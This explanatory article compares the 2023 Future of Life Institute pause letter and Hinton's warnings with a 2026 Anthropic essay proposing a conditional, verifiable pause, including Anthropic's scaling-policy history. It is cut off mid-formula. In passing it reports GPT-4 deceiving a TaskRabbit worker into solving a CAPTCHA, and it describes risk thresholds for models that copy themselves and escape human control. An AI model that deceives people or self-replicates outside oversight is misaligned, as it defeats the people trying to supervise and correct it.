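# Anthropic's 2026 conditional pause proposal and the 2023 pause letter compared

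## The 2023 letter, Hinton's warnings and Anthropic's 2026 essay

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to a defined kind of AI work, usually the building of models more capable than any that exist. Two documents brought the idea to a wide public. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had just released GPT-4. A few weeks after the letter, in May 2023, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to speak publicly about the dangers of a technology he had helped to invent. The second document was *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In it, Anthropic employees wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI work, and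 that they expected Anthropic to do so if its rivals verifiably did the same.

### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. The models that qualify change as the technology improves. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers create such a model through deep learning rather than by programming it line by line. They start with a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in connected layers, and feed it a very large body of text, images or other data. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. After enough adjustments,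 the network has learned patterns that nobody wrote into it. These patterns allow it to write software or answer questions in chemistry, but because nobody wrote them, its developers understand its inner workings poorly.

A training run is the long computation in which this learning happens. It needs compute, which means both the specialised chips, with their supporting software and infrastructure, and the amount of calculation they perform. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion steps, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few organisations can attempt it.

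Compute matters to any pause because it is measurable. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model, and that a pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold. The proxy has weakened since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more compute while they work on an answer.

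Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. A model learns its behaviour from data, so its developers cannot write good conduct into it directly. They have to train for it and then test whether the training worked. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton wanted some way of making sure that machines smarter than people would still do things that benefit people.

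Recursive self-improvement would begin when an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help, and the successor could then do the same. In Anthropic's 2026 essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how a company might reach that point gradually. Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Until 2023, people at Anthropic did all of this themselves. Then they began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025 they used coding agents, AI programs that write and edit whole files on their own, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. People still mostly chose the goals. Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable. A month earlier,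 in a London lecture quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* story that To Vima republished, Clark had said he thought it could come within two years, and possibly sooner.

### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023). The company said the model was less capable than people in many real situations but performed at human level on various professional and academic tests (quoted in Willison, 2023).

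The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after the release. It reached the wider public a week later, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March as the signing date. The institute had circulated the text under an embargo, but someone shared it on social media too early, and the list of signatories soon included people who had never signed. The institute's staff later said that they had tightened the process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

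Those staff also wrote the letter. They consulted the heads of several AI-focused organisations and several researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, a Quebec research centre, and Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* (2019) appears in the letter's references. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Some of them publicly qualified their support, and the institute acknowledged that not all of them agreed with every line.

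Elon Musk was the best-known signatory from outside the field. By the institute's own count, more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors signed within days. The total had passed 27,000 when Brown wrote about Hinton's departure from Google. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) puts it above 30,000 on the first anniversary. In August 2026 it stood at 31,810. Most of the signatures therefore date from the spring of 2023. They show how many people were alarmed in the months after GPT-4, but they are a poor guide to what those people thought later.

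The signatories addressed "all AI labs" and asked governments to act only if the labs did not do so quickly. In practice, the request applied to the very few companies able to train something larger than GPT-4, clearly including OpenAI. OpenAI had said that independent review might at some point be needed before training future systems. The signatories quoted that statement and replied, "That point is now." Their request did not cover other AI research or the use of products already on the market.

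### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton announced his departure on 1 May 2023 in an interview with Cade Metz of the *New York Times*. He was 75 and had worked on neural networks since 1972, when he was a graduate student in Edinburgh and few researchers believed in the idea. In 2012 he and two of his students in Toronto built a network that learned to recognise common objects, such as flowers and dogs, from thousands of photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later became chief scientist of OpenAI. Hinton became a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun.

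Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports this statement, which he made on Twitter to correct early accounts that made his resignation look like a protest against Google. In BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he also said that at 75 it was time to retire.

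Hinton signed neither the March letter nor a second one, which 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, released several days later. He told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before he resigned, so the absence of his signature is weak evidence of what he thought of the letters. He did tell the BBC, however, that he was against stopping development.

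Hinton never put his warnings in a document comparable to the other two. He addressed the general public through interviews and a talk at EmTech Digital, a technology conference, two days after Metz's article appeared. He was modest about remedies, describing himself as an expert on the science and not on policy. He told Metz that the best hope was for the world's leading scientists to work together on ways of controlling the technology.

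### Anthropic's essay of June 2026

Scientific American dates the essay to 4 June 2026. It came from the Anthropic Institute, which the company had announced on 11 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The institute combines three of the company's research teams: one tests the limits of what its models can do, one studies how people use them, and one tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. Accounts differ on which of the essay's two authors, Clark or Favaro, runs the institute. Anthropic gave the post to Clark, one of its co-founders, when it announced the unit, but press reports in June described Favaro as its head.

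The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, trains no frontier models and was asking other people to stop. Favaro and Clark wrote for Anthropic, which would have to stop its own work in a pause and had internal records of how much of that work Claude already did. The essay mostly presents those records and discusses the pause only near the end, in a few paragraphs under the heading "What should we do?"

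The essay has no formal addressee. The authors announced that they would organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies in the following months, and they wanted people outside the industry to take part. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark said more generally that the purpose was to give people "a sense of what's coming".

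The commercial setting drew as much comment as the argument. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before, and that its valuation of $965 billion had recently overtaken OpenAI's. She also recalls that in February Anthropic dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. The essay's offer to pause if others do is consistent with that reasoning.

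OpenAI had set out a different view one day earlier. It wanted democratic governments to determine the rules and did not think any one lab should decide the pace of AI, according to Chan and O'Brien's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter, was friendlier to the essay. Its *Statement* (2026), issued on 8 June, describes the essay as an "echo" of the institute's own appeal, which the institute says nobody had heeded.

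### Headlines and wording

Many readers learned of the essay through headlines that presented it as a demand. Nolan's article in *Fortune* ran under a headline in which Anthropic "urges a global pause on development". SiliconANGLE used a blunter title, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026), Isidore of CNN called the pause a "global freeze". The same reading appeared in China nearly two weeks later, when a centre at Fudan University published *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

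In Business Insider's *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal*, an Anthropic spokesperson denies that the company was calling for a pause and says it wanted its leading competitors to have systems in place that would allow for one. The essay's wording supports this. Favaro and Clark wrote of "the option to slow or temporarily pause", and Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and said he might want a brake later. Chan and O'Brien's headline for the Associated Press, in which Anthropic urges coordination "to allow for" a pause, is close to the essay's wording.

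The stronger headlines had some basis, since Favaro and Clark also thought that slowing the technology, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing". But they set no starting date and did not ask any company to stop work in June 2026. The AI researcher Gary Marcus criticized them for this. He told his followers to read the proposal carefully, and called it rhetoric that required nothing of Anthropic, about an option the company did not plan to take.

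| Text | Date | Author | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | 22 March 2023 (public on 29 March) | Staff of the Future of Life Institute, after consulting Bengio, Russell and others | All AI labs; governments if the labs do not act | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Hinton's interviews and talk | From 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, through Metz, the BBC and others | The general public | Leading scientists should work together on ways of controlling AI |
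| *When AI builds itself* | 4 June 2026 | Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic Institute | No formal addressee; policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies invited to talks | Build the means for a verifiable slowdown or pause, so that the world has the option |

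## A demand to stop now and a promise to stop if others do

The two texts describe much the same pause, in which the leading developers stop together and can check on one another. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted the labs to stop at once and work out the checking as they went, while Favaro and Clark wanted the checking in place before Anthropic stopped anything. They also expected the company to stop only alongside its rivals.

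### The wording of the letter

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute's central demand was that the labs stop "immediately" for at least six months. The demand was unconditional, so a lab could not answer that it was waiting for someone else to stop first.

The signatories then added that the pause should be "public and verifiable" and should include all key actors. This could mean that each lab should stop, announce it and let outsiders check, in which case a lab that stopped alone would have done its part. It could also mean that one lab stopping alone would not amount to the pause the signatories wanted. The Future of Life Institute's answers to questions about the letter favour the second reading. The institute wrote that the companies would probably like a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the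 pressure. Its staff therefore saw a collective-action problem, in which every company may prefer that all stop but each will carry on for as long as it expects the others to.

The 2023 letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. This is the only condition in the request, and it does not release the labs, because governments would then make them stop.

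The signatories did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. They called on developers and policymakers to develop, among other things, ways to track powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power alongside the pause, but the institute conceded in its answers that this work would take longer than six months. A lab that followed the letter in March 2023 would have had to stop before anyone could confirm that its competitors had stopped.

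Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the 2023 letter, and neither did Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis later said that a moratorium among the signatories would have been useless because the whole world, including China, would have had to stop, and he asked who would have monitored it. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. According to the Museum of Synthetic Voices, he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If so, six months without a larger training run might have delayed OpenAI only slightly, and lost time alone does not explain his refusal.

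### The wording of Anthropic's promise

The conditions in Anthropic's June 2026 essay match the two objections Hassabis had raised three years earlier. The essay describes systems that would let frontier developers verify that others around the world had stopped or slowed down, and that nobody was using a coordinated slowdown to get ahead in secret. If such systems existed, Favaro and Clark wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

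One condition sits inside the other. Let V stand for "verification systems exist", R for "rivals verifiably stop" and A for "Anthropic stops". The sentence then has the form

if V, then (if R, then probably A),

which is logically the same as "if V and R, then probably A". V may look superfluous, since rivals can hardly stop verifiably when nobody has a means of verifying. But it fixes an order of events. Someone has to build the systems, the rivals have to use them to show that they have stopped, and only then does the question of Anthropic's own conduct come up.

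"We expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's behaviour, and a wrong forecast is easier to excuse than a broken promise. A modest slowdown would satisfy "slow down or temporarily pause". The phrase about other developers does not include the word "all". Elsewhere in the essay, Favaro and Clark refer to multiple well-resourced labs in multiple countries, but they do not say how many would be enough, or what would start or end a pause.

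The sentence also commits Anthropic to nothing if its conditions aren't met, so the company could still stop alone. Favaro and Clark wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, because the main effect would be to change which company was in front.

A further difficulty is that conditional promises can sustain a joint pause but cannot start one. If every frontier developer adopted Anthropic's sentence word for word, they would all keep their promise by stopping together, but they would also keep it by all carrying on, because none would have seen the others stop. Somebody has to set a common date or go first. The 2023 signatories left this to governments, while Favaro and Clark left it to conversations that Anthropic planned to organise.

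### Having the option and using it

The essay unconditionally supports having the option to stop. That option consists of agreements, monitoring methods and working contacts that would let developers stop together if they decided to. Using it is a separate decision, so a company can coherently want the option while doubting that the time to use it will ever come. The letter's signatories asked developers to stop before any such arrangements existed.

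A company that stops before it can check on the others may fall behind one that cheats, but if it waits for the checks, it goes on building stronger models, and the wait could be long. Favaro and Clark pointed out that verification regimes for other technologies had taken decades to build, and added, "We don't have that long." If they are right on both points, the conditions of their promise may be met only after the danger that prompted it has arrived.

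Critics noticed that the essay commits Anthropic to little in the meantime. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that the company recognised the collective-action problem but answered it only by promising to do research and to help build the systems a pause would need. Neither these promises nor the conversations Anthropic planned to organise would slow the training of any model.

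### The promise Anthropic made alone in 2023

Anthropic had earlier made a third kind of promise, which depended very little on what rivals did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September of that year, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day. A Level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had its own required protections, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them.

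Under this procedure, Anthropic would test a model during training each time its effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. It would also test every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning before the real danger point, with a sixfold margin. After a warning, training could continue if the protections for the next level were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would stop and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock away the weights and consider deleting them.

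The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to existing models. It added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state pushing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments.

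People later disputed how firmly Anthropic had bound itself, and the early documents give some support to both sides. Anthropic wrote in the policy that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause", and in its announcement that the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary stop in such a case. But in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said it was adopting the whole scheme unilaterally, so it was reasonable for people to rely on the commitment.

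### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic widened the emergency exception to its promise before dropping the promise itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace the change to the second version of the policy, from October 2024. Under that version, Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then also press the US government to regulate. From then on the promise was conditional in principle, although most people outside the company still treated it as absolute.

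Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep its existing protections, publish a roadmap of safety goals and report on its models' risks every three to six months. The more demanding protections, including security good enough to prevent state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations to the industry that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

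Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the promise was one that Favaro and Clark repeated in June. If one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others moved ahead without any, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It rewrote the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have required a large sacrifice.

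In a post published on the same day, Anthropic (2026) added reasons drawn from experience. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because stronger models appear before such studies are finished. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections at higher levels were also more than any single company could achieve alone. For example, a RAND report had called its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have nominally kept its old promise by defining the higher levels so they were easy to meet, but it said this would have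 undermined the policy's intent.

Williams and Freund report another good argument for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to spend enormous sums or pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which might have misled outsiders about the risk. They also explain that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker protections and will raise them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

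Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. That is true of the general pledge, but two narrower duties to delay survive in an appendix on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

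Readers asked whether Anthropic could still stop for other reasons. Anthropic (2026) answered in April, with version 3.1, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require it, but this is weaker than a commitment to pause.

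What Anthropic would have to do therefore depends on the text one applies and on what its rivals are doing:

| What rivals do | 2023 letter | First scaling policy (September 2023) | Scaling policy since February 2026 | 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | Stop at once; governments impose a moratorium if the labs cannot agree quickly | Pause if protections lag behind its models | Delay only if it clearly leads, or if it has yet to match the strong protections of all its close rivals | No stop; work on verification |
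| Some rivals stop | Stop; governments make the others stop | The same | The same, but Anthropic is more likely to have a clear lead | Unclear, because no number of rivals is given |
| All stop, but nobody can verify it | Stop, and make the pause verifiable | The same | Probably no duty, for lack of clear evidence about rivals | No stop |
| All stop verifiably | Stop for at least six months | The same | Delay a highly capable model until it can show that it has contained the risk | Slow down or pause, as the company "expects" |

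The letter and the essay call for the same conduct from Anthropic only in the last case. In that case, the essay is stricter than either version of the scaling policy. Both versions allow a company with good safeguards to continue, but Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow down or stop with the others even if its own safeguards were good. In the other three cases, the essay is less strict than the first version of the policy, because that version could have stopped Anthropic while all its competitors continued.

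### The charge of self-interest

The timing of the essay made people suspicious. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic closed a $65 billion funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. Within days it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, sending the US regulator a draft prospectus to review before the public could see it. The essay followed on 4 June. The centre at Fudan University noted how close together these events were, and Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* asked, from an investor's point of view, why a company in that position would want to slow down.

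Some critics said Anthropic did not want to pause. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he does not think the call is genuine. He says Amodei wants to continue at full speed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all boarding a "hype train" about self-improvement. On this view, the essay is a kind of advertisement, because a product that may soon build its own successor would appeal to investors. The magazine also notes that two months earlier Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it, saying it was too good at finding weaknesses in software.

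Others thought Anthropic would benefit from a pause. *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own*, a blog post from Live in the Future, argues that a coordinated pause would freeze the companies' ranking with Anthropic on top. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, up from $9 billion in December 2025, and its valuation was $113 billion above OpenAI's. A pause in training would not stop sales of existing models, so the company with the best models could keep selling them while nobody was allowed to produce better ones.

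These accusations do not fit together very well, because a company that secretly wants the race to continue does not also want to freeze it. The leader's gain from a pause is also less clear than it looks, since a company whose revenue has grown fivefold in five months gives up a great deal by pausing. By the blog's own estimate, the frontier labs would forgo over $60 billion in total revenue in six months, though this is a rough figure that assumes Anthropic's growth followed a straight line between two points. The blog concedes that its argument does not establish bad faith, and it also gives the case for sincerity: Clark left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, and no competitor had published comparable figures about how much of its code AI was writing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described Anthropic as a mixture of marketing teams, researchers and "philosopher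 kings" who are sometimes in conflict. If he is right, Anthropic may not have a single motive.

The 2023 letter met similar suspicions. Many people said it merely fed the hype about AI, and François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a six-month moratorium on people overreacting. The institute replied that AI systems were already competitive with humans at many tasks, and that there was no natural barrier to more general systems. It admitted it might be wrong about this, but thought the consequences of being right were too large to ignore. It also pointed out that some dangers did not depend on forecasts, since researchers had already shown that a model meant for finding medicines could design chemical weapons.

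Elon Musk was a harder case because he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada in the month of the letter. He announced it in July 2023. He had an obvious interest in the leading companies pausing while he prepared to compete with them. In its published answers, the institute did not mention Musk's plans, but it replied to the related worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This reply is weaker when applied to a newcomer, because the letter asked only for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and anyone below that level could still train models, hire staff and buy chips. The pause idea was still associated with Musk in June 2026, when Statement ran the headline *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*.

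The suspicions about Musk and Anthropic rest on opposite effects of a pause. A fixed limit on capability helps companies below it catch up, while a stop that holds every company where it is favours the leader. Who benefits therefore depends on the design of the pause, and any developer who proposes one will probably benefit from some version of it.

### Motive and evidence

None of this settles whether a pause is a good idea, because a speaker's financial interests don't affect whether an argument is sound. Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one lab would mainly change which company leads. Williams and Freund took a different view when the scaling policy changed. They thought a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have moved others to tackle the collective-action problem. The two sides disagree about how governments and rivals would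 react if one company paused.

Motive matters when readers have to take the speaker's word for something. The letter's signatories relied mostly on published research and promised nothing about their own conduct. Favaro and Clark relied on internal records that outsiders could not inspect, and "we expect that we would" is a prediction about Anthropic itself. Anthropic's motives are part of the evidence for whether that prediction will come true.

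The sentence alone is weak evidence that Anthropic would stop. A reader might begin by thinking it equally likely that Anthropic would stop when its conditions were met and that it would find an excuse. If a sincere company would publish such a sentence nine times in ten and an insincere one eight times in ten, because neither gives up much by publishing it, then reading it should raise the probability of sincerity from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If Anthropic instead stopped training alone for some months, which a sincere company might do one time in five and an insincere one only one time in a hundred, the probability would rise to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an act that requires a company to give up a lot is much more informative than one that doesn't. And if Giansiracusa is right that there is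 "zero chance" of a slowdown, Anthropic will never have to keep its promise.

If Anthropic's rivals ever do stop, refusing to join them would be embarrassing, because journalists, employees and politicians could quote the promise back at the company. The history of its scaling policy gives some indication of how much embarrassment it can bear. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy and whom the June essay thanks for comments, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself.

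Many people had that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought any lab's safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund were less critical. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they noted that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that it was bound.

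A sympathetic reader can find a consistent principle in this history. Amodei declined to sign the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause without any means of checking it, and the 2026 essay supports a pause only with such means. On this reading, the first scaling policy was an exception, an experiment in acting alone that Anthropic gave up. A critic will see a company that has revised its conditions whenever they threatened to become burdensome. Amodei has written that much stronger action may one day be warranted, but only on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than exists now. A commenter quoted this line beneath *Anthropic's Pause Is the Most Expensive Alarm*, a LessWrong post that imagines the company stopping alone, and dismissed the story as wish fulfilment.

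Better evidence would have to come from sacrifices Anthropic makes before its rivals act. It could, for example, open its training runs to outside inspection or spend heavily on the systems its promise depends on. Williams and Freund had already suggested another test in their analysis of the scaling policy. They argued that if the real obstacle is a collective action problem that only strong regulation can solve, Anthropic should campaign for such regulation harder than it was at the time.

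## The dangers each text gives as its reason

The 2023 letter gives four dangers of increasingly capable AI as its reasons for a pause. The 2026 essay focuses on recursive self-improvement, a single process inside AI companies that could cause all four.

### The letter's four questions

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and whether they should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. It added that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions, an objection that would hold even if the risks were small. Hinton named several of the same dangers a few weeks later.

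The institute cited twelve works to support its general statement that AI poses profound risks. They ranged from a paper on the harms of large language models to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The letter's urgency came from a narrower claim, that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The institute supported this claim with two reports on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote one of them, so the letter relied on a developer's account of its own model, as Anthropic's essay would three years later.

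"Human-competitive" is a loose term. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a more exact measure, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic's essay, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, a year after the letter, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later. The institute's description therefore overstated what the models of 2023 could do, at least for software work lasting more than a few minutes. Its assumption that no natural barrier would stop models from improving has proved much more accurate.

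The pause proposed in 2023 would have addressed some of these dangers better than others. GPT-4 could already write propaganda and do some office work, and it would have stayed on the market. Halting work on larger models might have kept those problems from growing, but would not have removed them. A halt could in principle prevent the replacement of humans and loss of control, because those dangers depend on systems that did not yet exist. For propaganda and job automation, the institute made separate requests, including watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm, and institutions to deal with economic disruption.

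Favaro and Clark mention versions of all four dangers, but mostly as consequences of AI that speeds up its own development:

| Danger | 2023 letter | 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Machines fill information channels with untruth | Influence operations tailor manipulation to each person, and governments watch whole populations |
| Work | AI automates all jobs, including fulfilling ones | Small companies do the work of huge ones, and human labour may stop being competitive |
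| Replacement | Nonhuman minds outnumber, outsmart and replace people | A self-improving model could come to dominate the economy |
| Loss of control | People lose control of civilisation | Faults in models compound as each model builds the next |

### Hype, present harms and the reasons people signed

Critics in 2023 complained that the Future of Life Institute exaggerated what AI might do and neglected the harm it was already doing. As part of its reply, the institute pointed to recent incidents. OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out. A news report described a person who had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. These cases support the claim that existing models could do damage, but they are weak evidence that a larger model would escape human control.

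The institute denied that it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage among the harms of AI systems "of any capacity", and noted that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and arms control for autonomous weapons. It thought people could work on both kinds of problem. This answers the accusation of indifference, but not the more practical complaint that six months without larger training runs would do little for someone whom an existing system had treated unfairly.

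Many signatories shared the critics' priorities. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

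Several signatories of the 2023 letter signed mainly to draw attention to AI's risks. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would have been content if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. They often worried about near-term dangers: more convincing phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnappings, emotional attachment to chatbots, and an arms race in AI weapons. Winfield objected to how AI was being developed, calling the whole approach "bad engineering" and comparing it to a railway company that moved fast and broke things.

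About a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec approached responded, and the two deliberately wrote to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT, so the study cannot show what tens of thousands of later signatories thought. It does show that a signature is poor evidence that the signer accepted the letter's diagnosis. All the respondents shared a narrower belief, that companies were developing AI too fast. That belief is a reason to slow down, but it doesn't explain why development should stop at GPT-4 or why it should stop for six months.

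### The essay's evidence of AI speeding up AI research

*RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea behind the essay, recursive self-improvement, to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. In December 2025, OpenAI too described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, Axios reported. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

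Favaro and Clark added data from inside a frontier company. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic cannot attribute every line and the code not attributed to Claude includes automatically generated code that no person typed.

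The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity, not quality. They also cite a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The authors thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

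People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but self-reports are still unreliable. METR (2026) also criticised a survey used in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and question framing, among other problems.

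Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. In a standard economic model, the increase in a researcher's total output is then

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8,

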